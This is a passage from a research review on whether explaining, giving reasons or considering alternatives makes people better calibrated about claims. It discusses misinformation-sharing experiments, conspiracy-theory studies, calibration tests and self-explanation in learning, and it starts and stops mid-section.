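Writing reasons lowered sharing, but the main statistical test, which compared absolute falls, gave no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether the headline was true (p = 0.80). The percentage fall was about twice as large for false headlines, but people shared those less often to begin with, so the same absolute fall would be a larger percentage. The accuracy question alone came closer to having a significantly larger effect on false headlines (p = 0.07).

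Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer the ratio of false to true headlines shared, because platforms care how much of the content in circulation is false. They give the example of someone who shares 20% of the true content she sees and 10% of the false. Assuming she sees equal amounts of each, if both rates fall by five points, false content falls from a third of what she shares to a quarter.

Raising the ratio of true to false content that people share is a reasonable goal for a platform, but the ratio can rise without people getting better at telling the two apart. Suppose someone shares 20% of true content and 10% of false content, then becomes stricter while her discrimination (d′) stays the same. When she shares only 5% of the false content, she shares about 11% of the true content, so the ratio rises from 2 to about 2.3.

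Writing reasons made participants less likely to share headlines they had just judged accurate. It hardly affected their sharing of headlines they had judged inaccurate, which was already rare (6% of the time without giving reasons and 5% with). Since participants had judged a mixture of true and false headlines to be accurate, sharing of both kinds fell. This looks much more like a uniform drop than Fazio's result does.

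The researchers discarded about a quarter of all responses as spam, mostly based on what participants had written. Participants who had to write reasons gave the researchers more text to judge, so the filtering may have made the groups differ in more than their instructions.

Prompts that require no explanation can also reduce sharing of false headlines more than true ones. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled experiments in which people thought about accuracy before deciding what to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prompts widened the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines from 0.053 to about 0.091, mostly because intentions to share false ones fell by about 10%. Capraro and Celadin (2022) report that most accuracy prompts reduce sharing of fake news without affecting sharing of real news. They include Fazio's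 prompt in this group and name the one by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues as an exception.

So an explanation may not be necessary for Fazio's effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested what explaining adds to an accuracy question, and they did not detect a larger added effect on false claims than on true ones.

The effects of accuracy prompts are also less stable than the pooled figures suggest. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* describes an attempt to replicate an experiment on COVID-19 headlines. The researchers found no effect with 701 participants and a small one after adding another 882. In the original experiment, people had become more willing to share true headlines but no less willing to share false ones.

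In *I Think This News Is Accurate*, Capraro and Celadin had people endorse that sentence about a headline. People then shared less fake news and more real news, and in the first study the total amount of sharing stayed the same. A general reluctance to share can't produce that pattern. However, this result is about sharing rather than belief, and endorsing a sentence requires no explanation.

### Thinking again without explaining

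*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) measured belief in political headlines to test whether thinking longer makes people more accurate or only better at defending their own side. Participants answered yes or no to whether each of 16 headlines accurately described something that had actually happened. About 600 people answered twice, first within seven seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, then with no time limit or memory task. About 400 others answered once, without any pressure. Including an earlier test on politically neutral headlines, the research involved 1,635 people.

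When people had time to think, they accepted fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. This held whether or not the headlines suited their politics, and the test on neutral headlines gave the same pattern. Because the answers were yes or no and the researchers analysed them as odds, the result is close to a rise in d′, so it is better evidence of improved discrimination than a widening gap between average ratings would be.

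It is unclear how much Bago and colleagues' result implies about explanation prompts, because nobody in the experiment wrote an explanation. The improvement was also relative to answers that people gave in a hurry and while distracted. The seven-second limit was the average time that people in a pre-test had needed to read a headline, so some participants may have barely had time to finish reading. In most experiments with explanation prompts, people give their first rating at their own pace, so explaining would have to improve on answers they have already had a chance to think about.

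People who answered once at leisure accepted more true headlines that went against their politics than people under pressure did, but pressure made no difference to how often people accepted true headlines that suited their politics. This is the most encouraging result, because it suggests that thinking helped people accept some unwelcome truths as well as reject falsehoods.

People who first gave a hurried answer did not get the full benefit of thinking again. On headlines that went against their politics, they were still more likely to accept false ones and reject true ones than people who answered only once. Bago and colleagues describe this as anchoring, meaning that people's second answers stay close to their first. For the same reason, an experimenter who asks for confidence both before and after an explanation might underestimate the effect of explaining. She could check by having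 another group explain first and rate their confidence only once.

### Explaining a conspiracy theory

Vitriol and Marsh (2021), in *A Pandemic of Misbelief*, applied the procedure from the zipper experiments to conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In December 2020, they asked 232 Americans to rate how well they understood three such theories, including "How the Chinese government engineered the coronavirus (COVID-19) as a bioweapon". About half then explained the causal logic of each theory. The others, the intended control group, listed as many characteristics of each theory as they could. Both groups then rated their understanding again.

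The average rating rose from 0.38 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 after an explanation, although the researchers had expected it to fall. It rose by about as much after a description. More people lowered their ratings (41%) than raised them (30%), so those who raised them must have changed them by more on average.

Vitriol and Marsh asked about support for conspiracy theories only once, after the writing, so their data do not establish their conclusion that explaining or describing a theory can increase support for it. People whose self-rated understanding had risen supported the theories more, but they may have done so before they wrote. They also tended to score higher on a general inclination to see conspiracies, which the researchers had measured a few days earlier. Everyone in the experiment wrote something, so it also can't show how ratings would have changed without writing.

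Vitriol and Marsh suggest that self-rated understanding may have risen because people knew so little about these theories that writing anything down made them feel more knowledgeable. It is also odd to ask people how well they understand how something happened when they may think it didn't happen. Someone who thinks the bioweapon theory is nonsense might start at the bottom of the scale for that reason. After writing out what the theory claims, she could reasonably report that she understands it better without believing any of it.

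Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, did measure belief before and after their prompts. (This Meyer did not work on the zipper experiments.) Street epistemology means asking someone how they arrived at a belief and whether they have doubts, without arguing against it. The researchers tested parts of it on 2,036 Americans, who each reflected on a statement they had rated 6 or more out of 10.

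The statement was a conspiracy theory for three-quarters of participants. Some of them listed their reasons for believing it, others listed their reservations, and others discussed both with a chatbot. The remaining participants listed their reservations about a statement on food, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

Average belief fell in all four groups, and the drops did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers infer that reflection weakens many kinds of beliefs and warn that it could weaken true ones. That would be close to a uniform drop across true and false beliefs, but the researchers chose the food statements because they weren't conspiracy theories, so the statements aren't necessarily true.

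A bigger problem is that no group rated a statement twice without reflecting on it in between. The researchers had selected statements that people rated highly the first time. Some of those ratings would have been high by chance and would have fallen the second time with or without reflection. This effect, called regression to the mean, might explain why belief fell even among people who listed reasons in favour, although justifying a policy position tends to strengthen it. It might also help explain why belief did not fall significantly among the most conspiracy-minded third of participants, who may answer such questions more consistently.

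The two conspiracy studies therefore offer no firm evidence that explaining changes belief in either direction. They show that people can rate their understanding of a false claim higher after explaining it, so an experimenter can't assume that explaining a falsehood will weaken belief in it.

### Asking how you know and asking how it works

Fazio's instruction left open whether the headline was true, so people trying to follow it would naturally look for evidence, such as whether they had read the story elsewhere. Vitriol and Marsh asked people to explain the logic of a theory, under a title worded as if the Chinese government had in fact engineered the virus. To answer, people had to think of steps that would make the story work. Looking for evidence would plausibly expose more falsehoods than filling in the story.

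The results fit this idea, since people became less willing to share false headlines after the first instruction and rated their understanding of false theories higher after the second. But none of these experiments tested both instructions on the same claims. The claims and the measures also differed, and either difference could explain the contrast. In the conspiracy experiment, listing a theory's characteristics raised ratings by about as much as explaining it causally, so the effect was not specific to causal explanation.

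Neither instruction is quite right for experiments on claims about mechanisms. "How do you know?" can produce reasons for a belief that don't include a mechanism. To develop their checklist, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected people's reasons for judging claims accurate or inaccurate, and none of the most common reasons was a causal account. The most common reasons for believing a claim were that it fitted the person's past experience (120 uses), that the person was guessing (104), and that other trusted sources confirmed it (54). The most common reasons for disbelieving a claim were that the person did not want it to be true (99), that they would have heard about it if it were true (91), and that it seemed motivated or biased (90).

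The question "How does it work?" calls for a mechanism, but it usually implies that the claim is true. To avoid this, the experimenter could instead ask what would happen, for example by having people describe, step by step, what happens to the temperature of a closed kitchen when someone leaves the refrigerator door open. They would then have to work out the mechanism without being told the outcome.

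A prompt can also ask for both sides. In the control condition of *When Truth Misleads* (2026), participants rated a claim, then listed reasons for it, reasons against it and whatever made them uncertain. This prompt doesn't favour either answer, but it asks for arguments rather than a mechanism.

### Truth and plausibility

In most sets of headlines, the false ones are also less plausible. *What Makes News Sharable on Social Media?* (2023) reports, from three studies with 3,492 people, that headlines people perceived as accurate were more likely to be true. A selective drop in these experiments may therefore depend on the headlines' plausibility rather than their truth. Fazio warns that her results might differ for stories that are less obviously true or suspect.

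The reasons that people gave Jahanbakhsh and colleagues make this worry more serious. Someone who checks a claim against her past experience is checking how plausible it is, so she would accept plausible falsehoods and reject implausible truths. The researchers add that a clash with experience is some evidence against a claim, but a fit is hardly any evidence for it, because many things that never happened would have fitted just as well. Many participants treated a fit as sufficient.

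Fazio's repeated headlines provide a partial test, because seeing a claim again tends to make it seem truer without changing whether it is. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that this effect is smaller when people think about accuracy the first time they see a headline. Fazio's participants had rated only their interest the first time, so the repeated headlines probably seemed somewhat truer to them. Explaining lowered intentions to share false headlines by 0.42 when the headlines were new but by only 0.22 when they were repeated. Fazio suggests that explaining was less effective for repeated headlines because people were more likely to think they were true.

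If Fazio is right, the effect of explaining was about half as large for equally false headlines that felt a little more familiar, as we would expect if the drop depends on plausibility. But the evidence is indirect, because she did not measure belief, and without the prompt people were no more willing to share repeated headlines than new ones.

Thinking made people more likely to accept true headlines that went against their politics, the opposite of what we would expect if it only strengthened their first inclinations. But a headline can be unwelcome and still plausible. Real political events also get a lot of coverage, so a reader who stops to think may remember hearing about one. By contrast, thinking about an open refrigerator is more likely to remind her of the feeling of cold air on her legs.

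Explaining therefore seems most likely to do harm when a claim about a mechanism is true but counterintuitive. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the claim that there are more trees on Earth than stars in the Milky Way. It is true by the usual estimates of about three trillion trees and a few hundred billion stars, but few people know either number. Someone who has to explain how she knows whether the claim is true will probably find nothing in its favour, and she may recall that the galaxy is enormous. If the drop in confidence depends on how plausible a claim sounds, she will lose as much confidence in this one as in an equally implausible falsehood. She would keep her mistaken belief about the seasons, because it sounds right.

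AUROC for distinguishing truths that sound wrong from falsehoods that sound right would then fall, because confidence would fall only in the truths. None of these experiments varied truth and plausibility separately, so they cannot show whether this happens.

Fazio's data, which are available online, could provide a rough first test. Her headlines came from an earlier experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand on how accurate headlines seem to people. Combining the two datasets could show whether explaining reduced sharing as much for believable false headlines as for unbelievable ones, and whether it reduced sharing of true headlines that people found hard to believe. But there are only twelve headlines of each kind, and they report political stories rather than describe how things work, so testing claims like the one about the refrigerator would still require a new experiment.

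## Calibration research on giving reasons for and against an answer

Calibration researchers measure confidence directly, using questions whose answers they already know. In the standard task, a person reads a general-knowledge question with two possible answers, chooses one, and says how likely she is to be right. Her confidence can only run from 50% to 100%, because she should have chosen the other answer if she thought it more likely. For example, one question asks whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Someone who wrongly picks India at 90% is as confident as someone who correctly picks Rome at 90%.

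People are usually overconfident on these tests. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report in *Reasons for Confidence* that people in earlier studies were right only about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain. The researchers suspected that people who favour an answer concentrate on the evidence for it and neglect the evidence against it. If so, making people write down both kinds of evidence should reduce their overconfidence.

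### Listing every reason, or only one

Their first experiment had 68 participants. Each answered ten questions normally, then ten others after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Vague memories and gut feelings counted as reasons. Participants rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7 and spent about three minutes on a question.

| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons | Significant change? |
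|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 0.629 | 0.669 | No |
| Mean confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 | Yes |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 | Yes |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 | No |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 percentage points, 2.3 because people were less confident and 4 because they got more questions right.

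Resolution, the closest measure in the table to discrimination, doubled, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that listing reasons helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It can't rule this out either, since each person answered only ten questions.

The researchers pooled everyone's answers because ten answers per person were too few to score each person separately. A pooled measure can improve without anyone getting better at judging their own answers. For example, if listing reasons lowered the confidence of only the least knowledgeable participants, more of the high-confidence answers would come from people who know a lot, and pooled resolution would rise. Koriat (2012) later defined resolution within a single person, which is the sense that matters here.

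The second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which kind of reason produced the effect. Everyone first answered 30 questions without giving reasons. For another 30, they chose an answer, wrote down reasons, and then stated their confidence. One group wrote the best reason for their answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table shows each group's results before and after the new instructions.

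| Reason requested | Share correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 0.624 → 0.622 | 0.722 → 0.716 | 0.098 → 0.094 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Against the chosen answer | 0.638 → 0.653 | 0.713 → 0.704 | 0.074 → 0.052 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.645 → 0.646 | 0.712 → 0.703 | 0.067 → 0.057 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The only statistically significant change was the fall in calibration error among people who gave a reason against their answer. Koriat and colleagues conclude that giving reasons against an answer improves calibration and giving reasons for it doesn't, presumably because people are already thinking of the supporting reasons.

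The table supports this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. Calibration error fell by 0.006 and mean confidence by 0.009 both for people who wrote one supporting and one contrary reason and for people who wrote only a contrary reason. The researchers compared each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other groups, so it is unclear whether asking for contrary reasons alone worked better. They also dropped 11 people who had mostly written supporting reasons when asked for contrary ones, but the result was still significant with them included.

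A further group of 44 people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, and this didn't help either. The researchers noticed that when people gave a reason on each side, the opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one. Writing out all the reasons on both sides, as in the first experiment, may be harder to do half-heartedly.

### Whether contrary reasons produce a uniform drop

In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated at 0.66 with the rated strength of the first reason for the answer they chose. It correlated at 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the answer they rejected, and at −0.02 with that of the first reason against the answer they chose. The contrary evidence had no detectable bearing on their confidence, even though they had written it down and rated it.

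This seems to conflict with the finding that contrary reasons improve calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that producing contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in general, while they still rank their answers by the evidence for them. Such a uniform drop would correct some of their overconfidence without changing their AUROC. The suggestion is plausible but untested, because the researchers found no significant fall in mean confidence in the second experiment and did not report resolution for it.

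Later work offers some support for the effect on overconfidence and less for any further benefit. Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995) cites a 1985 study by Hoch as another success for considering the opposite. But Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, two of whom had helped run the experiments on listing reasons, write in *Categorical Confidence* that few remedies for overconfidence have worked, and that those few may have told people which way to change their stated confidence without giving them a better sense of what they knew. Asking people why they might be wrong strongly hints that they should be less sure.

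In a training experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people feedback on their calibration after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, as would happen if people had simply learned to lower their confidence. Koriat and colleagues reply that people who listed reasons improved about as much without feedback, so they must have been weighing the evidence differently. They may have been, but being asked for reasons could also have hinted that they should lower their confidence, which would not require feedback.

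### How explaining a claim can make it seem more likely

People's confidence hardly changed when they gave a reason for an answer they had chosen themselves, but explaining a claim picked by an experimenter often raises it. In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Koehler found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argues that people temporarily assume a hypothesis is true in order to explain it, then check how well it fits the evidence, which leads them to neglect the alternatives. More recently, Tešić and Hahn also describe the rise in confidence as a consistent finding.

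*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports experiments in which explaining a belief helped people keep it after they learned that all the evidence for it was made up. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, along with each man's answers to a test of willingness to take risks. Half of the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. The experimenters then told most of the students that both firefighters were fictitious.

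In the second experiment, some students wrote an explanation of the pattern before learning that it was fictitious, and others did not. All the students then estimated the percentage of risky choices that successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make on new test questions. The table shows the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, so a positive number means the students linked risk-taking with success.

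| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious men succeed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told the cases were fictitious | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Told, without having explained | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Told, after explaining | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

Learning that the evidence was invented removed more than half of the difference between the two sets of students if they had not explained the pattern, but only about a sixth if they had. These proportions are rough because each group had just ten students, but the effect of explaining was significant both here and on a combined measure of belief. In the first experiment, where everyone wrote an explanation, beliefs survived better among students who gave a general causal account than among those who only restated the two men's answers. This difference was not reliable in the second experiment.

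It can be reasonable to keep a belief after learning that the cases behind it were invented. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a student who explains why firefighters must take risks may remember real evidence or notice a real mechanism, and neither depends on the invented cases. But explaining preserved opposite beliefs in the two groups of students, and risk-taking can't make firefighters both more and less successful overall. An exercise that strengthens whichever belief a person already holds can't separate true beliefs from false ones.

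### Explaining an alternative

Hirt and Markman tested whether a second explanation undoes the effect of the first. In one study, 307 students saw firefighter cases that favoured neither a positive nor a negative relationship between risk-taking and success, and rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). Students who explained nothing averaged 8.24. Those who explained a positive relationship averaged 10.12, and those who explained a negative one averaged 5.87. Students who explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 9.0, whichever pair they explained, about the same as those who explained nothing.

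Another study shows when this fails. In May and June 1993, 115 baseball fans read scouting reports on the seven teams in a division of the National League and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win it. Before estimating, some explained how the Expos might win, and some of them then explained how another team might win. One of the other teams, the Florida Marlins, was in its first season, and the fans expected it to finish last.

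| What the fans explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining a believable rival brought the estimate of the Expos' chances back to where it would have been without any explanation, while explaining an unbelievable rival barely changed it. Across the groups that explained a second team, fans who rated that team's chances lower rated the Expos' chances higher.

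The fans who explained a win by a believable rival also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies above the Expos, even when that rival was the Cardinals or Cubs. The Phillies went on to win the division. This suggests that a second explanation can lead people to a right answer that nobody mentioned, but the evidence comes from a single season, and knowledgeable fans already knew that the Phillies were leading.

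### When explaining raises confidence and when it lowers it

These results fit together if confidence depends on how the case for a claim compares with the case for its rivals, as far as the person can see either. Let a be the strength of the case she sees for her claim, and b the strength of the case she sees for the alternative. A simple rule would then be

confidence = a / (a + b)

Suppose she starts with a = 6 and b = 4, so her confidence is 0.60. If she explains the claim successfully and raises a to 9, her confidence rises to 0.69. If she gets stuck and lowers a to 3, her confidence falls to 0.43. If she explains the alternative well enough to raise b to 7, her confidence falls to 0.46. If she tries to explain the alternative but fails, and lowers b to 2, her confidence rises to 0.75.

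A successful one-sided explanation raises confidence, while a failed explanation or a successful competing one lowers it. People who expected to be able to explain a zipper and couldn't lowered their ratings. In the experiment by Vitriol and Marsh, people who managed to write something about a conspiracy theory raised theirs on average. Giving supporting reasons made no difference to people who had just chosen an answer, because those reasons had already gone into their choice. Fans could not make the Marlins a believable alternative.

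The rule summarizes separate experiments, none of which tested all of it at once. It also leaves out the general loss of confidence that spread from zippers to snow. Whether a claim is true isn't part of the formula, so under the rule, confidence will fall further for false claims than for true ones only if explanations of false claims fail more often or if their rivals are easier to explain.

Counterintuitive truths are likely to have the opposite pattern. If the woman with the refrigerator gets stuck explaining the coils, a falls. If the experimenter asks for the other side, she can easily write that cold air comes out of the door, which raises b. Either change lowers her confidence. She is more likely to stay confident in her mistaken belief about the seasons, because if she has never understood how the tilt of the Earth's axis causes them, she will find the correct alternative as hard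 to defend as a Marlins win. The advice to consider the opposite therefore helps least when the opposite is true but sounds absurd.

### When most people choose the wrong answer

*Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) found that people were more confident when they chose the popular answer to a question, even if that answer was wrong. People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which suggests that they have some sense of what they know. But in Koriat's study, confidence seemed to follow the truth only because the popular answer is usually right.

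The pattern has replicated well, at least in Koriat's own research. Koriat (2011) found it again when people compared things they could see, and *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports it across 16 experiments in several subject areas. It implies that if most people think an open refrigerator cools a closed kitchen, they will tend to be more confident than the minority who are right.

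Koriat and Adiv (2015) explain this with a self-consistency model. Roughly, people answering a question draw a few considerations from a largely shared stock, choose the answer that most of those considerations favour, and are more confident the more the considerations agree. If most of the shared stock favours the wrong answer, people who choose it will usually find more agreement among their considerations than people who choose the right one.

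We can use the model to work out what a prompt might do if it only made people think of more considerations from the same pool. Suppose that on a misleading question, three in ten considerations favour the right answer. Each person draws considerations at random, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and gives the share that favour it as her confidence. She draws three without the prompt and seven with it.

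| Misleading question | Three considerations | Seven considerations |
|---|---|---|
| People who choose the right answer | 22% | 13% |
| Mean confidence in right answers | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mean confidence overall | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Thinking of more considerations makes everyone less confident, because seven considerations rarely all support the same answer. Average confidence shows only this drop. After the prompt, fewer people choose the right answer. People were already more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, and that gap has grown by about three percentage points.

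An ordinary quiz could easily hide this. Suppose that seven in ten considerations favour the right answer on 80% of the questions and the wrong answer on the other 20%. Over the whole quiz, the prompt would raise the share of right answers from 67% to 72% and lower mean confidence from 0.79 to 0.73, so overconfidence would fall from 12 points to almost nothing. The first experiment on listing reasons produced similar results, with more right answers, slightly lower confidence and much less overconfidence. People in that experiment could still have done worse on the questions that mislead most of them.

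Whether they did is unknown, because Koriat and colleagues did not report separate results for questions that misled most people. At least one question did, since the share of people who answered correctly in earlier testing ranged from 32% to 97% across the questions. The calculation also assumes that a prompt adds considerations at random, but an instruction to look for contrary reasons should bring up more of the minority considerations, which favour the truth on a misleading question. That would help if people gave those considerations any weight, but the correlations with reason strength suggest they gave them very little.

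One objection is that misleading questions are rare outside psychology experiments. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that much apparent overconfidence comes from how researchers choose their questions, and that people judge their knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample of what they normally encounter. Koriat agrees that such samples tend to favour the right answer. Their argument is a good defence of people's confidence in general, but it doesn't help with counterintuitive truths, where a prompt that performs well on a fair sample could still do harm.

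### Scientific truths that conflict with intuition

Even people who have studied science find counterintuitive truths harder to accept than obvious ones. Shtulman and Legare (2020) report in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* that people are slower and less accurate at verifying "oaks are alive" than "owls are alive". Biologists count anything with a metabolism as living, but people intuitively associate life with moving under one's own power. Conversely, people take longer to judge that rivers are not alive than that rocks are not.

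Shtulman and Legare asked 134 undergraduates to judge scientific statements as quickly as possible, using a task that Shtulman and Valcarcel developed in 2012. They varied whether the statements were true separately from whether they agreed with intuition, which experiments on headlines failed to do. For example, "bricks have weight" and "snowflakes have weight" are both true, but only the first agrees with intuition.

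Shtulman and Legare tested whether the difficulty only reflects which words usually go together. Most people accept that cows drink milk, for example, presumably because they so often hear the two words together. The researchers measured how closely the words in each statement were associated in ordinary language and how well the statement fitted people's intuitive theories of the subject. Both predicted speed and accuracy, but the measures of intuitive theories explained three to five times as much of the variation. This is discouraging for explanation prompts, because an intuitive theory is a set of beliefs about causes, and asking people for a mechanism encourages them to use it.

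The students answered quickly, however, and did not explain their answers or rate their confidence. Shtulman and Legare think that people who learn a scientific theory keep the intuitive one, and that the two compete whenever they give different answers. If so, the extra time students took to judge "oaks are alive" may be the time they needed to override the intuitive theory. An explanation prompt would allow much more time, and could well help someone who has learned how a refrigerator moves heat but first thinks of cold air. Someone who never learned this would have only the intuitive theory to explain with, however much time she had.

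## Learning research on self-explanation and knowing what one knows

Education researchers use the term self-explanation for explaining material to oneself while studying it, for example by stopping after each sentence of a textbook to say what it means and how it fits with the rest. People who do this can draw on what they have just read as well as on intuition. Self-explanation usually helps people learn. There is less evidence on whether it helps them judge what they know, which is closer to the question about confidence, and the results are mixed.

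### Learning more from a text

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain a passage on the human circulatory system to themselves as they read it. A comparison group read the passage twice, which kept the study time equal, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. The students who explained the passage were better at recalling the material and applying it to new problems.

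Bisra and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis combined 69 comparisons between students who were prompted to explain and students who were not. The prompted students scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average (g = 0.55), so an average student in that group would score higher than about 71% of those without prompts. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the results by what the prompts asked for.

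| What the prompt asked learners to do | Effect on learning (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualise | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify | 0.42 | 20 |
| Think about their own thinking | 0.19 (not significant) | 3 |

Prompts to explain had larger effects than prompts to justify, which fits the distinction between giving a mechanism and giving reasons. But different studies used different prompts, and their material may have differed too. Effects were larger when people studied a text (0.79) than when they solved problems (0.48), so differences in the tasks could explain part of the gap between prompts.

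Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found that self-explanation prompts led to small to moderate gains on mathematics tests taken immediately after the exercise, but they found much more limited evidence for gains in classrooms or after a delay.

None of these results shows that people who explain get better at judging what they know. If a student's score rises from 50% to 65% and her confidence rises by the same amount, she has learned something, but she may be no better at telling which of her answers are wrong.

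### Judging which texts one has understood

To measure this kind of judgment, researchers have people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. They then calculate the correlation between each reader's ratings and scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the ratings don't predict the scores at all. Without help, readers average only about 0.24.

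Many studies use a correlation called gamma. To compute it, researchers leave out tied pairs of texts, count the pairs that the reader's ratings put in the right order, subtract the pairs in the wrong order, and divide by the total number of remaining pairs. With a gamma of 0.24, a reader orders 62% of these pairs correctly. If each item is either right or wrong and no ratings are tied, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so 0.24 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.62. Like AUROC, gamma doesn't change if a person lowers all her ratings by the same amount.

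Calibration can improve even when this correlation does not. In an experiment reported in *Selective benefits of question self-generation and answering for remembering expository text*, people wrote and answered conceptual questions about what they had read. Compared with rereading, this improved their memory for concepts and their calibration, but not their ability to tell which material they knew better. Overconfident people can become better calibrated just by learning more, because their scores rise closer to their confidence.

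Thiede, Griffin and colleagues (2010), in *Poor Metacomprehension Accuracy as a Result of Inappropriate Cue Use*, argue that readers can misjudge their understanding because they rely on the wrong signs of it. Three of these researchers had tested in 2008 whether explaining a text gives readers better signs. They randomly assigned 94 psychology students to read difficult texts once, twice, or twice while explaining them to themselves the second time. The four texts that counted covered evolution, volcanoes, ice ages, and racial differences in IQ scores. Students rated their understanding of each from 1 to 7, then judged 16 to 20 statements that required inferences from the text.

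| Instruction | Average rating | Average test score | Correlation between ratings and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read once | 4.60 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Read twice | 4.45 | 68% | 0.39 |
| Read twice, explaining the second time | 4.62 | 71% | 0.63 |

The students who explained judged their own understanding significantly more accurately than those who only read twice, yet they rated it no lower on average and scored about the same on the tests. Comparing only average ratings would have missed the effect of explaining. In the zipper experiments, by contrast, ratings fell, but nobody checked whether they had become more accurate.

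The size of the improvement is uncertain because each student's correlation came from only four texts. All three groups also found the same texts hard, averaging about 60% on the ice-age text and at least 79% on the IQ text. A student could therefore have had a high correlation just by noticing that the ice-age text was difficult for anyone, without knowing much about her own understanding. The instructions also told students to ask whether each paragraph raised new questions, so some of the benefit may have come from looking for gaps rather than from explaining.

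### How an explanation can inform the person giving it

To explain the improvement, the researchers propose that people can't observe their own understanding directly. They infer it from cues, such as how familiar the topic is, how easily the text reads, or how much of it they remember. A paragraph on ice ages can be easy to read and still leave a reader unable to say why the ice advanced. If she tries to explain it, how well she does is a better cue, because a test that requires inferences depends on much the same knowledge as the explanation.

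On this account, trying to explain matters more than how good the explanation is. In the 2008 experiment, explaining didn't raise test scores, but it helped both strong and weak readers judge their own understanding. Someone who notices that her explanation is bad has still learned something about what she knows.

We can write the account as a simple formula. If a person's ratings are related to her scores only through one cue, and the relationships are linear, then

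accuracy = reliance × validity

where accuracy is the correlation between ratings and scores, reliance is the correlation between ratings and the cue, and validity is the correlation between the cue and scores. Suppose that reliance is 0.9. If she relies on how easily the text reads, and this has a validity of 0.25, her accuracy is about 0.22. If she relies on how well her explanation went, and this has a validity of 0.7, her accuracy is 0.63. The inputs are invented, but they show how a change of cue alone could produce a difference as large as the one in the experiment.

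Two experiments published in 2013 support the idea that the cue comes from giving the explanation. College students read five texts. Some expected to explain the texts later but never did, while others explained them after reading. Only the second group's ratings predicted their test scores better than a control group's did. Expecting to explain may be enough to help people learn, though. In a Japanese meta-analysis of seven reports with 289 participants in all, it improved comprehension by an estimated 0.51 standard deviations, although a new experiment in the same paper found no effect.

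Timing also seems to matter. When people write a summary or list keywords, their judgments of how well they understood the texts improve more reliably if they first read all the texts and then write from memory. Right after reading a text, they can still remember its wording, so they can summarize it well without understanding it. An explanation prompt that lets people copy phrases from a claim they have just read could mislead them in the same way.

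A 2020 meta-analysis makes the case for self-explanation look weaker. It covered seven methods of improving readers' judgments, with 2,236 participants. The average correlation was 0.14 without these methods and 0.41 with them. Self-explanation was the only method without even a marginally significant average effect. Only two studies of it qualified, one with a clearly positive result and one with a slightly negative one. The meta-analysis left out the 2008 experiment because its students also read the texts twice.

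In the study with the negative result, students who explained were, if anything, less likely to say they had judged themselves by their understanding. Explaining during a first reading may have left them too little attention to notice how well they were explaining. This would account for why explaining helps more consistently on a second reading, but with so few studies, the difference could be due to chance.

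The most effective method in the meta-analysis was to tell students that the tests would ask for inferences and show them sample questions, without requiring them to explain anything. Otherwise, many students assume that understanding a text means remembering its details, and judge their understanding by how much they remember. In *Improving Metacomprehension Accuracy in an Undergraduate Course Context*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues combined this method with self-explanation in an undergraduate course. Combining them makes sense for teaching, but the results can't show how much self-explanation contributed.

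### When a misconception is easy to explain

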